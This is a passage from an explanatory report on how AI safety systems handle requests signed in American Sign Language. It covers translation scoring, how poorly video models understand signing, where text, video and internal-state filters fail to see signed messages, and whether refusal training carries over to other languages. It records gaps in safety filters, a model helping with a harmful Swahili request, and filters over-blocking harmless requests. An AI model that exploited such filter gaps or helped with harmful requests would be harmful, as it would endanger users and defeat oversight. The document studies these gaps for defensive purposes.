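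All these figures are invented, because Google DeepMind's announcement doesn't report how often SL2T keeps the part of a request that a safety decision depends on. That rate can't be worked out from SL2T's BLEURT score, because a translation can lose points for harmless changes in style, and one that drops a "not" can still keep most of its points.

### Why average scores hide decisive words

The problem is easiest to see with BLEU, the older measure based on shared words and phrases. In its usual form, it counts sequences of up to four words:

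BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on. B is a penalty that lowers the score when the translation is shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

If the reference is "I did not take the pills last night", a translation that drops the negation, "I did take the pills last night", has a BLEU score of about 61 out of 100. Every word of the translation occurs in the reference, as do five of its six two-word sequences, three of its five three-word sequences and half of its four-word sequences. Multiplying these shares gives 0.25, whose fourth root is about 0.71. This is then multiplied by a penalty of about 0.87 for the missing word.

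A translator might instead write "Last night I skipped my pills". This has the right meaning but shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so BLEU scores it zero, far below the translation that reversed the meaning.

Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, so one paraphrase doesn't reduce the total to zero. But the score still depends on matching words, which is why good human translators can score badly. The Deaf signer in Tanzer's test scored only 13.0 BLEU.

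BLEURT should be more sensitive than BLEU to a missing "not", since it is designed to compare meaning. The two measures can also rank systems differently. *SONAR-SLT* describes a translator that scored higher than an earlier system on BLEURT but lower on BLEU. Even if a measure scored every sentence perfectly, the average could still hide rare errors. Suppose a system drops the negation in 10 of 1,000 sentences, and each mistake lowers that sentence's score by 30 points. The average falls by only 0.3, from 70 to 69.7. If those ten sentences came from people describing what they had or hadn't taken, the errors would matter more than everything else in the test.

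Overall translation scores can also hide poor reading of fingerspelling, and *SignGPT* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations that found this. This is a particular problem for a filter, because the most important word in a request may be a fingerspelled name. *FSboard* (Georg, Tanzer and colleagues, 2024) contains over three million characters of ASL fingerspelling, collected from 147 Deaf signers using smartphones. With data like this, a developer can measure spelling errors separately from the overall translation score.

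For safety, the most useful test would pair sentences that differ in one detail that changes the meaning, such as a headshake or the direction of a verb, and count how often the translation keeps the difference. The minimal translation pairs of Karabüklü and colleagues, whose recordings showed how often ASL marks questions only on the face, come close to this, but they were not written as requests to an assistant and don't include results from a safety filter.

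### The limits of low-stakes use

Google consulted Deaf organisations and specialists through the AI Sign Language Advisory Committee. Google DeepMind and the committee wrote an impact report on the capabilities and current limitations of SL2T in the keyboard and in Live Transcribe, an app in which users can sign their side of a conversation. The launch announcement describes the report but does not mention a safety filter for signed requests or a test of how translation errors would affect one.

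Glenn (2026) reported the tool's launch for Slator, a translation industry news outlet, in *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool ‘Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication’*. That limit would exclude many of the messages that matter most to a safety check, such as those from someone who has taken too many pills or is afraid to go home.

A restriction like this makes sense for planned uses. A hospital, for example, can read it and book a human interpreter. It is much less useful for an assistant on a phone, where a conversation about homework or the weather can turn to self-harm in the same app. A person in distress is unlikely to stop and consider whether the keyboard is suitable.

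Public descriptions of the feature don't always convey the limit either. Schenck told readers that their phone was ready to be "your on-demand ASL interpreter". A human interpreter can stop and ask what a signer meant, but SL2T's users have to notice a wrong sentence themselves.

### When the answer is signed too

A system can also translate the signing into English and then sign the assistant's reply. Li and colleagues built one for ASL called SignGPT. The British Sign Language project that Brown and colleagues describe is also called SignGPT, but it comes from a different team.

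SignGPT first translates the user's movements into English. A separate language model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, generates a one-sentence reply from the translation. SignGPT then converts the reply into the movements of a signing avatar.

The researchers tested the chain on 1,000 signed questions from How2Sign, the collection of instructional ASL videos. They compared SignGPT with MotionGPT, a model for general human movement that they had retrained on signing. The language model in the middle was the same for both. They scored each stage separately, using BLEU for translation and an automatic ranking model called DialogRPT to estimate how well a reply suited a question:

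| What the score compares | Measure | MotionGPT | SignGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The translated question with the true question | BLEU | 10.26 | 21.83 |
| The English reply with the translated question | DialogRPT | 0.681 | 0.714 |
| The English reply with a translation of the signed reply | BLEU | 4.90 | 13.69 |
| A translation of the signed reply with the true question | DialogRPT | 0.089 | 0.236 |

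MotionGPT's translations of the questions scored less than half as high as SignGPT's, but the English replies fit the translated questions almost equally well, at 0.681 and 0.714. The language model can write a sensible answer to a mistranslated question, and neither a person reading only the English nor a text filter applied to it would detect the error.

The scores are much lower when DialogRPT compares the signed reply with the user's original question. Mistranslated questions account for only part of that drop, because producing the signed reply and translating it back into English for scoring also add errors. Li and colleagues therefore treat the automatic scores for the later stages as diagnostic tools, not direct measures of quality. The system also received body positions extracted in advance, so the test left out errors from processing raw video.

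A developer could add an English filter at two points in this chain, on the translated question and on the written reply. A filter on the reply would be less dependable than in a text assistant, because the user never sees the English that the filter approved. Suppose the language model writes "Don't take any more pills tonight" and the avatar leaves out the headshake or the sign for "not". The user would then be told to take more pills, even though the filter had correctly approved the English sentence. Google DeepMind is already working on generating sign language as well as translating it, so this problem could reach ordinary phones before long.

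## Showing the signing directly to a video model

A user can also skip translation and show the signing to an assistant that accepts video. The model then has to understand the signed request and decide whether to answer it. In tests published up to August 2026, general-purpose models understood very little signing. A model that cannot understand signing cannot fulfil a harmful signed request, but it will also miss a signed message from someone in danger.

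### From video to tokens

Language models process tokens, which are small units of text, so a video must be converted into a similar form. The system first selects still frames, either a fixed number per clip or a fixed number per second. A visual encoder, a neural network trained on images, divides each frame into patches and represents them as numbers. Another component converts those numbers into tokens. The language model processes these together with the user's words and writes its answer one token at a time.

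*The Visual Iconicity Challenge* (Keleş, Özyürek and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a typical case. Its clips of single signs lasted 2.4 seconds on average at 50 frames per second, or about 120 frames, and each model received eight frames from each clip. For Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from China, the eight frames came to about 1,165 tokens, compared with 86 for the question.

So many frames are left out mainly because processing them all would take too many tokens. At the same number of tokens per frame, one minute of video at 50 frames per second would take about 437,000 tokens, and Qwen3-VL-32B can hold only 262,144 at once. Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *CNSL-bench* that many tests of video understanding use two frames per second. That is usually enough to tell whether somebody is cooking or playing football.

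Some models no longer depend on one fixed set of frames. GadgetBond's *Google’s Gemini can now watch video like a researcher* (2026) reported in September that Gemini models can search inside a clip, alternating between reasoning and looking at the video again. This reduces token use by up to 88 percent and improves accuracy on long videos. It might also help a model interpret an unclear sign, if the model can identify which moment to review.

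### What falls between the frames

Signing changes faster than most video scenes. Google DeepMind's SL2T team says that tracking a signer's hands, face and body at high frame rates is difficult and computationally demanding.

At two frames per second, the frames are half a second apart, so an eyebrow raise lasting 0.3 seconds has a 60 percent chance (0.3 / 0.5) of appearing in one. A single frame that shows the raised brows still doesn't show how long they stayed up, so a question could still be mistaken for a statement.

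Low frame rates can also hide repeated movements. A system needs more than two frames per cycle to follow one reliably, so a head that shakes twice a second requires more than four frames per second. At two frames per second, every frame catches the head at the same point in the cycle, so it appears still and "I don't take the pills" looks the same as "I take the pills". Sparse frames could also make the different forms of SICK hard to tell apart, because they differ only in the hand's movement.

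### Naming single signs

*Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, published in April 2026, tested models on 668 clips, each showing one sign, from WLASL300, a set of 300 ASL signs. The instructions told the model to act as an expert annotator and reply with the exact English gloss.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, naming 24.4 percent of the clips correctly from 64 frames each. GPT-5 reached 15.6 percent with eight frames. The open models, whose weights anyone can download, all scored below 2 percent. The best specialised classifier for this set scores about 90 percent.

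The comparison favors the classifier, which only has to choose among 300 labels, while a general-purpose model can reply with any word. When the researchers listed all 300 glosses in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 32.3 percent. Given the alphabetical list, Qwen3-VL-32B answered ABOUT, the first entry, for 457 of the 668 clips. Gemini's score may be too high, because the clips come from online videos and Google has not disclosed whether it trained on them.

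Sending more frames did not help much. GPT-5's score fell from 15.6 percent with eight frames to 12.0 percent with 64, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by less than one point. Sending too few frames therefore can't be the main reason for the low scores on single signs, although it may matter more for facial grammar, which this test did not cover.

*SignRAG* (2026) attributes the problem partly to the visual encoder, which developers of general-purpose models do not design for the fine visual detail of signing. An experiment by Hu, Sun and colleagues in *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) supports this. They trained a small video model to translate ASL and scored it with BLEU-4, the usual form of BLEU. The model scored 1.79 out of 100 when the encoder was kept fixed during training, and 8.06 when the encoder was trained too.

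Errors on single signs compound in a sentence. A system that recognised each sign 24 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get all six signs of a short request right about once in 5,000 attempts. At 90 percent per sign, it would succeed slightly more than half the time. In real sentences, context helps a system guess signs, but the signs also run together, which makes each one harder to recognise.

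The WLASL300 study also included a yes/no test, which is closer to what a safety alert would do. The question was whether a clip showed a particular sign, and half the clips did. Given only the sign's English name, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered yes for 94 percent of the matching clips, but also for 47 percent of the others. With a written description of how the sign looks, those figures fell to 68 and 8 percent. Even then, it would make a poor alarm for a rare sign, because if one clip in a hundred contained the sign, only about one alarm in 13 would be correct.

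### Translating whole sentences

In August 2026, Hu and colleagues reported results for continuous ASL from two collections: How2Sign, with its instructional videos, and OpenASL, which draws on a wider range of online video. They also showed how far a small open model, InternVL-2.5-1B, could improve with training on ASL:

| Model | How2Sign BLEU-4 | How2Sign BLEURT | OpenASL BLEU-4 | OpenASL BLEURT |
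|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 24.6 | 1.63 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.41 | 30.9 | 3.82 | 36.5 |
| InternVL-2.5-1B, before ASL training | 0.08 | 23.9 | 0.35 | 19.8 |
| InternVL-2.5-1B, after ASL training | 15.54 | 50.4 | 20.75 | 61.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 30.9 BLEURT on How2Sign is no evidence that it understands ASL, because models with virtually no understanding of the language scored about 32 in Tanzer's 2024 test. Its result on OpenASL is slightly more encouraging, though scores from different collections are not strictly comparable. Hu and colleagues do not report how many frames they sent to GPT-5 and Gemini, and different settings might have produced somewhat better translations.

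The small model's improvement matters more for safety. Most of it came from ordinary training on pairs of ASL videos and English translations, which alone raised the How2Sign score from 0.08 to 13.89. Hu and colleagues found that the model still focused heavily on clothing and the background. They got the rest of the improvement by steering its attention toward the hands, the face and the moments of greatest movement, and by adding a round of reinforcement learning. The videos totaled a little over 1,000 hours, and the main training run took about six days on eight graphics processors, which is a small job for a large AI company.

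The trained model still made mistakes that could lead an assistant to misunderstand a user. In one How2Sign clip, an instructor tells viewers to do push-ups every day, but the model translated this as "we just did those pushups every day". A similar error could turn a question about what to do into a report of something the user has already done.

### Evidence from other sign languages

Some tests used newer models, but none of these tests covered ASL. Keleş and colleagues tested models on 96 signs from Sign Language of the Netherlands and later added models from 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 28 of the signs to their meanings, choosing from all 96, compared with 17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 matched 14 and GPT-5 matched 15. Hearing people who had never learned to sign matched 40, and a deaf signer of Turkish Sign Language who didn't know the sign language being tested matched 57.

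The models did best on signs that look like what they mean, such as TELEPHONE, PISTOL and TO-WRING. A model that relies on this resemblance could recognize PISTOL in a sentence about a toy but miss the signs that make the sentence harmless. It might also recognize nothing in a statement of despair whose signs don't look like what they mean.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at describing how the signs looked than at giving their meaning. It correctly identified features such as handshape, location and movement 72.5 percent of the time, close to the hearing non-signers' 79.4 percent.

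Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap with 6,707 signs from Chinese National Sign Language. They showed models each sign as a written description, a drawing and a video, and asked them to choose its meaning from four options. GPT-5 chose correctly for 90 percent of the descriptions and 67 percent of the drawings. For videos it scored 53 percent at two frames per second and 57 percent at ten. Guessing would give 25 percent, and three students of sign language averaged about 97 percent on a sample of the videos. The text score probably overstates what GPT-5 knows about signing, because a description can reveal the answer, as when the one for "laptop" mentions striking keys.

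Multiple-choice tests also don't show how badly a model can misread a sentence. Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 a video of someone signing "The weather is very nice today. It's neither cold nor hot." Gemini 3 Pro translated it as "forget", with the explanation that the signer had pointed to her head and then waved the memory away. GPT-5.1 identified only the number one.

*SLU-2K* (Testa, Baraldi and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on collections of German and Chinese signing in June 2026. It scored below 1 BLEU-4 on both. When its translations were used to answer multiple-choice questions about the original sentences, the results were no better than chance. Two systems trained specifically on these collections did far better, with up to 75 percent of answers correct on the German material. But the one tested on the Chinese material answered only 25 percent of questions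 about numbers correctly, which would be a serious weakness if a user were signing how many pills they had taken.

### What newer models may be able to do

Newer models have replaced all the general-purpose models in these tests, so the test scores don't measure how well the assistants of December 2026 understand ASL. There appear to be no published ASL results for Gemini 4, GPT-6 or the latest Claude models, although the companies may have run private tests.

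General-purpose video models could plausibly become much better at understanding ASL. Google's SL2T model already translates ASL far better than the general-purpose models tested so far, and its developers say they are working to extend the technology to "frontier AI capabilities". They don't say when, or whether this means Gemini will understand signed video directly. Testa and colleagues also think future general-purpose models may learn to understand signing without special training. A new model might therefore read ASL well even if its developer hasn't announced or tested the ability.

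### How poor comprehension affects safety

Suppose a model understands a share c of signed requests. Among the harmful ones it understands, it refuses a share s. Among messages of distress it understands, it recognises a share d as needing help. If a request the model doesn't understand never gets a useful answer, then

harmful requests fulfilled = c × (1 − s)

messages of distress missed = 1 − c × d.

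Raising c makes the first figure larger and the second smaller. The next table uses invented numbers, with d at 90 percent throughout:

| Request | Understood (c) | Refused if understood (s) | Harmful requests fulfilled | Distress missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed in English | 100% | 98% | 2% | 10% |
| Signed, poor comprehension | 10% | 60% | 4% | 91% |
| Signed, good comprehension | 90% | 60% | 36% | 19% |
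| Signed, good comprehension and better refusals | 90% | 98% | 1.8% | 19% |

When its comprehension is poor, the model fulfils few harmful signed requests, even though it refuses only 60 percent of those it understands. A developer who looked only at the number of harmful answers might conclude that the refusal training worked in ASL. An update that improved comprehension would then raise the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 4 to 36 percent. To keep it at 4 percent, the model would have to refuse about 96 percent of the harmful requests it understood.

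A model may get better at understanding ASL without getting better at refusing harmful signed requests, because the two abilities can come from different training. Hu and colleagues taught their model ASL with videos and translations, none of which showed it when to decline a request. Refusals learned in English may carry over to signing, but the developer has to test whether they do. The same problem arises in spoken languages that a model understands poorly.

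This accidental protection also harms users. In the example, harmful answers are already limited to 2 percent when users type in English, so the model's poor comprehension of ASL makes signing no safer than typing. But it causes the model to miss 91 percent of distress messages in ASL, compared with 10 percent in typed English, and the people affected include signers who find it hard to explain a crisis in written English.

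A video model that doesn't understand ASL might still detect some emergencies from other visual cues, but it could miss a crisis that someone describes calmly.

A model may also recognise only part of a signed message, as is usually the case. If it recognised PILL but missed a headshake, it might answer a different question from the one the user asked. A safer reply would be that it didn't understand, with a suggestion to type instead. In the WLASL300 test, the open model Nemotron answered 335 times that it did not know the sign. Those answers lowered its measured performance, but they would be better for a user in distress than a confident wrong guess like Gemini 3 Pro's "forget".

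## What text, image and video filters read

If a video model misses a signed message, a separate filter that can read signing might still catch it. A filter's input may be typed words, speech transcripts, video frames, several media at once, or the assistant's internal calculations.

A woman might sign "What time does the pharmacy close?" to an assistant that accepts video, with no sound or captions. Every text, image and video filter should allow this request. If she then signs "I'm afraid to go home tonight" from the same chair, against the same background, a filter meant to detect users in danger should react. Unless her fear shows, only a filter that receives some of the signed language can tell the two messages apart.

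### Typed words and transcripts

Llama Guard, a typical text filter, is a language model that Meta fine-tuned on safety data to judge conversations between users and assistants. It processes the text of a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe, with a category for any harm it finds. It can't process a request signed on video unless other software first translates the signing into text.

Researchers often score filters with a measure called F1:

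F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The F1 score combines P, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and R, the share of harmful items that the filter flags. A filter that catches 80 percent of harmful messages, and is right about 90 percent of those it flags, has an F1 of about 85 out of 100. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 66.0 on five collections of written prompts and replies. That figure measures performance on written text, so it can't be applied to a silent video.

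Developers of voice assistants can turn speech into text and reuse their text filters. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o by running its moderation classifier on transcripts of audio conversations, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*. The transcript of a signed request would be blank or contain a few stray words from background speech.

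OpenAI's newer voice models can listen and talk at the same time. The *GPT-Live System Card* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes checks on both sides of the conversation as it unfolds. If these checks detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. A Deaf user could read the resources but might not hear the spoken message.

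In one test, OpenAI transcribed recordings from users who had agreed to share them, generated replies and judged whether the replies were safe. On self-harm cases chosen to be difficult, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96 out of 1, up from 0.89 for the earlier voice model. These scores measure the safety of the replies, not how often the live checks caught a problem. In the card, OpenAI does not specify whether those checks use transcripts or sound, and does not mention video or sign language.

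### Pictures and video

Image filters check for visible harm, such as weapons, injuries or nudity. Some classify an image together with the conversation around it, and these can fail badly when the conversation is missing. Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision for conversations about images, and when Zhu and colleagues gave it images alone, it labelled every one safe. Its F1 score was therefore zero, but its accuracy still averaged 64 percent because most of the images were harmless.

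*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides 1.5 million training examples for three separate image-filtering tasks: judging an image alone, judging a written request about an image, and judging an assistant's reply to such a request. The distinction is useful because the same photograph of a kitchen knife is harmless with a question about chopping onions but alarming with a threat.

Each example has one of five safety levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. Wang and colleagues labeled the requests and replies by combining the outputs of three existing filters, which often differed. Human reviewers checked 4,500 examples and found that 94.3 percent were labeled correctly. The best filter trained on this data beat earlier ones by about 4 percent in F1.

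A signed request doesn't fit this scheme. All the examples are still images with written text, and the request always has its own place in the input. When someone signs, the request is inside the picture, so the filter would be judging an image of a person in a room with no separate request attached.

*SAFEWATCH* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter built for video. The filter first divides a video into events, using a small network adapted from one that finds cuts between shots. It takes one frame from each event, compares the parts of that frame with a set of written safety policies, and keeps the parts most relevant to each policy. It then produces a description of the video, a yes or no for each of six categories (sexual content, abuse, violence, misinformation, illegal activity and extremism), and an explanation.

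Chen and colleagues sample so few frames because unsafe behavior is usually consistent within an event, which makes sense for a fight or a fire. But a woman signing in front of a plain wall would probably count as a single event. Ten seconds of her signing, filmed at 50 frames per second, could then shrink from 500 frames to one, which might show a hand near her chin.

The training data came from two million videos, some real and some AI-generated. Several AI models proposed and discussed a label for each video, and people checked samples of the results. On real videos, SafeWatch averaged 72.6 percent accuracy in identifying the violated policy, compared with 43.4 percent for GPT-4o and 29.1 percent for the model Chen and colleagues started from. It also reached 79 to 88 percent on child safety, firearms and road accidents, which were not among its training policies.

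These are strong results for judging scenes, which requires only a small part of a video. Accuracy fell by less than one percent when the researchers discarded up to 90 percent of the video tokens. A filter can discard much less of a signed sentence without misreading it, since losing a headshake can reverse the meaning.

A scene filter may still help some signers. SafeWatch's data has subcategories for self-harm and depression, so SafeWatch might detect a visible injury or a person in obvious despair, but the woman in the plain room shows neither.

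### One filter for every medium

Zhu and colleagues' filter, OmniGuard, accepts text, images, video and audio, alone or in combination. To show why combinations matter, they pair the words "I want to fly" with a picture of a person standing on a rooftop. Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest that the person is suicidal. If the person signed those words, a filter that couldn't understand ASL would process the rooftop scene but miss what the person said.

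The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that already handled all four media, on more than 210,000 examples. Each example had a safety label and an explanation written by a larger model. About 85 percent of the training videos they list were AI-generated clips from a single collection. The rest came from collections of fake news, pornography, TikTok videos unsuitable for children, and surveillance footage. All the audio was in English, and 10,000 of the audio clips were written prompts read aloud by a computer.

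The larger version of OmniGuard averaged an F1 of 77.2 on text and 74.9 on images, and scored 90.9 and 71.8 on two video collections. On audio, it scored 87.8 on computer-read prompts but 43.7 on a collection made to test toxic speech detection.

One experiment looks encouraging for signing. Zhu and colleagues repeated OmniGuard's safety training with one medium left out, then tested the filter on that medium. F1 averaged 79.4 on the omitted medium, compared with 81.8 when the training included it. For video, the figures were 76.6 and 78.9. OmniGuard had evidently learned something about harm that didn't depend on the medium.

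But the underlying model already understood speech, pictures and video before any safety training began. The experiment doesn't show that it could understand ASL, and safety training can't carry over to a message that the model doesn't understand. The result does suggest that a filter built on a model fluent in ASL might need less signed safety data than expected, though a developer would have to test that.

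The same dependence applies to general-purpose models used as filters. Google's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* recommends Gemini for checking text, images, video and audio. A filter built this way would understand ASL about as well as the underlying Gemini model, which understood it poorly in the published tests.

Google's Live API, which developers use to build real-time assistants on Gemini, accepts images, audio and video and answers in audio, according to the company's specifications. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that can reject prompts and prevent harmful output. The categories that developers can adjust include harassment, hate speech and "dangerous" content, which Google defines as content that promotes, facilitates or encourages harmful acts. Whether content falls into these categories depends on what the person means, so a filter would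 have to interpret signing to apply them to it.

### Filters inside the assistant

Some filters read the assistant's internal states, which are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a request. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such filter from the Chinese company Alibaba. The filter converts the numbers from three layers into risk scores for 29 categories, one of which includes suicide, self-harm and domestic violence. It scores the request before the assistant starts to answer, then scores the answer as the assistant writes it. The filter does not change the assistant, and it reduced the output speed of a model with 122 billion parameters by at most 2.3 percent.

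This design has an advantage for signing because PGuard uses the assistant's own interpretation of the request. A separate video filter may fail to interpret a signed request that the assistant interprets correctly. If the assistant can reply sensibly to a signed "I'm afraid to go home tonight", its internal states must contain some trace of that meaning for PGuard to use.

If the assistant understands nothing, there is no such trace. Lin and colleagues acknowledge more generally that PGuard depends on how much safety-relevant information the model's internal states contain.

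PGuard also has to recognise the trace. Its developers trained it on 228,592 text samples and 98,247 samples combining images with text, but no video or audio. A signed message may leave a different trace from a typed one with the same meaning, and PGuard might not recognise it.

PGuard's best average F1 on written requests with a 9-billion-parameter assistant was 83.6, about level with the 83.4 of a leading separate text filter. On requests with images it averaged 74.1, well ahead of the 47.4 for Llama Guard 4, a separate filter that accepts images. PGuard's lower score on images than on text suggests that images are harder for it, even after training on nearly 100,000 image samples.

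### The same signer in front of each filter

| Filter | What it receives from the woman's video | Language it receives | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter on the request | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| Filter on a speech transcript | A blank transcript | None | Nothing |
| SafeWatch | One frame per event | At most a fragment of a sign | A woman in a plain room |
| OmniGuard | The video and a silent soundtrack | Signing, but only if the underlying model understands ASL | Probably just the scene |
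| PGuard | The assistant's internal states | As much as the assistant understood | The assistant's reading of the message |
| Text filter on the answer | The assistant's reply | English | The reply |

Some of this table follows from how the filters work and needs no experiment. A text filter gets the same empty input whether the woman signs a question about the pharmacy or signs that she is afraid, so it can't tell the two apart.

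The entries for SafeWatch, OmniGuard and PGuard are predictions. All three filters would receive some input derived from the signing, and they could do better or worse than predicted. No sign language collection appears among OmniGuard's 15 benchmarks, PGuard's more than 30, or the datasets in SafeWatch's main results. SafeAtlas-VL uses only still images and text. A few signers may appear by chance among SafeWatch's two million videos, but that would not show whether the filter can interpret signing. These filters' coverage of signing is therefore unmeasured and could be above zero.

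A test of harmless messages would not fill the gap, because every filter in the table would probably allow the question about the pharmacy, even the filters that received no language.

### Checking the answer

When a request arrives as raw video, a filter on the answer matters most, because the English reply may be the first text in the exchange. The same filter can check spoken replies, since a Deaf user would need a transcript anyway.

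Protection also depends more on the answer filter when the request is signed. Suppose that, in typed English, a request filter and an answer filter each catch 90 percent of harmful exchanges, and that their misses are independent. Then only one harmful exchange in 100 gets past both. If the request is raw video and the request filter catches nothing, the answer filter still catches 90 percent, so ten in 100 get through. These figures are invented, and real filters may well miss the same cases, which would make the difference smaller.

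Assistants usually display an answer as they write it, so a filter that waited for the end would act after the user had read the harmful part. PGuard reduces this problem by scoring the answer continuously. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86.3 percent within the first tenth of their length.

An answer filter is much weaker when the answer is harmful only in the context of the request. Suppose a user signs, "My sister says she doesn't want to be alive. Should I leave her alone tonight?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, give her some space." Without the request, the reply looks like ordinary family advice.

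In a typed conversation, a filter can read the request and the answer together. SafeAtlas-VL's examples for judging replies always include the written request for this reason. With raw signed video, the filter can read only the answer, and short answers such as "Yes" or "That should be fine" give it almost nothing to judge. If the missing request lowered the answer filter's catch rate from 90 to 80 percent in the invented example, 20 of every 100 harmful exchanges would get through instead of 10.

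### The cost of blocking too much

Filters also block harmless requests, and checking the assistant's answer may reduce how often this happens. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) argue that filters on requests block too much because they don't check how the assistant would respond. Many assistants already answer an alarming request with a refusal or a warning, so there is no harmful answer to block. They built OutGuard, which reads internal states as PGuard does, but trained it to flag an exchange only when the answer would be harmful.

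With LLaVA 1.6, an open model that accepts images, OutGuard missed 5.5 percent of harmful answers and wrongly blocked 7.5 percent of safe ones. On datasets outside its training data, it missed 2.1 percent but wrongly blocked 20.8 percent. Signed video would differ even more from that training data.

Li and Zhan also used XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but are not, and added an AI-generated picture to each. OutGuard still blocked 58 to 63 percent of them, depending on the assistant, while the other filters blocked 71 to 100 percent. Lin and colleagues used the original written questions, and PGuard wrongly flagged 10 to 18 percent of the requests but only 1 to 2 percent of the answers. The two studies used different assistants and materials, so their rates aren't comparable, but in both, looking at the answer went with fewer wrongful blocks.

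On collections of everyday harmless text, PGuard blocked 3.7 to 5.1 percent of requests and 2.3 to 2.8 percent of answers. At 2.5 percent, it would block an answer every other day, on average, for someone who asked 20 harmless questions a day.

Lin and colleagues sent the answers that PGuard flagged to a slower, separate filter, which cut the share of harmless answers blocked in one collection from 0.215 to 0.056 percent. The second filter can't catch harmful answers that PGuard missed, because it receives only the ones PGuard flags. It is also a text filter, so it would have to review the answer to a signed request without the request itself.

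A developer could block all video that the filters can't read. That would stop every harmful signed request, but it would also leave the woman in the plain room without an answer about the pharmacy.

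## Whether safety training in English carries over to other languages and media

There appear to be no published tests of whether models trained to refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them when they are signed in ASL and shown as raw video. The nearest evidence comes from other written languages and from ordinary video.

### The case for transfer

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that inputs with the same meaning produce similar activations inside a model, whatever their language or medium. The researchers found this similarity in the middle layers for sentences in different languages, and found much the same pattern in models that accept images or audio. If this also holds for signing, "I'm afraid to go home tonight" would produce similar activations whether the user typed or signed it, and a response learned in English would apply to both.

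Researchers can also look for refusal itself in the activations. They give a model many harmful and many harmless requests, average the activations for each group at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

The result, r, is called a refusal direction. Strengthening it while the model runs makes refusals more likely, and removing it makes them less likely, so the direction helps cause refusals.

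*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether a refusal direction computed from requests in one language would control refusals in others. According to a follow-up study, Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), it did so almost perfectly. But the directions all came from languages in which the models already refused reliably. The result shows that these languages share a mechanism for refusal, but it doesn't show that teaching a model to refuse in English is enough to make it refuse in other languages.

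Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether safety training in English carries over to other languages. They took two Llama models that other developers had altered to remove their refusals, and trained them on 2,889 English examples to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. They then tried 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to an average of 68 percent of requests before the English training and 5 percent after it.

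This is good evidence for transfer, but results for individual languages varied widely. The larger model still gave harmful answers to 20 percent of requests in Slovenian and 14 percent in Slovak, compared with 0.05 percent in English. Training on all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian figure to 1.5 percent. That training set was 12 times as large, which may explain part of the improvement. But a set six times as large, covering only the six most widely used languages, left Slovenian at 11 percent, so the Slovenian examples probably helped too.

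The test may also make transfer look easier than it is. Removing a model's refusals can leave traces of its earlier safety training, and a model that had never learned to refuse in a language would have no such traces to build on.

### Languages with little safety data

Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. The 2026 review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* finds that safety training mainly helps in languages that are well represented in a model's general training data.

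Ivanova tested one open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on harmful requests machine-translated into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model failed to refuse 5 percent of the requests in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut the Belarusian figure to 1 percent, but the Bashkir and Tajik figures fell only to 41 and 43 percent. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect in any language. In both languages, the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlapped heavily, so there was little difference to compute a direction from.

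These figures don't measure how often the model gave harmful help, because Ivanova counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, including some that may have been confused or useless.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English refusal signal appears when a request is in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. They computed a direction for each language in the same way as for English, then compared the two:

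retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100.

The dot denotes the dot product, which measures how closely two directions agree. Suppose harmful English requests lie 10 units from harmless ones along the English direction. If harmful Twi requests lie only 0.6 units from harmless Twi ones along that direction, Twi retains 6 percent of the English separation.

The main results cover 12 combinations of three small open models and the four languages. The retained share for directly translated requests was below 10 percent in all but Swahili in Llama, where it was 27 percent. In six combinations it was negative, meaning that harmful requests lay slightly farther from refusal than harmless ones did.

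A low share could mean that the model didn't understand the language, and these models often produced repetitive or garbled text. But Oppong and colleagues also describe a case in which Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had understood the request and helped anyway. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows that a model can learn to understand a language without learning to refuse in it.

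### Models that seem safe because they don't understand

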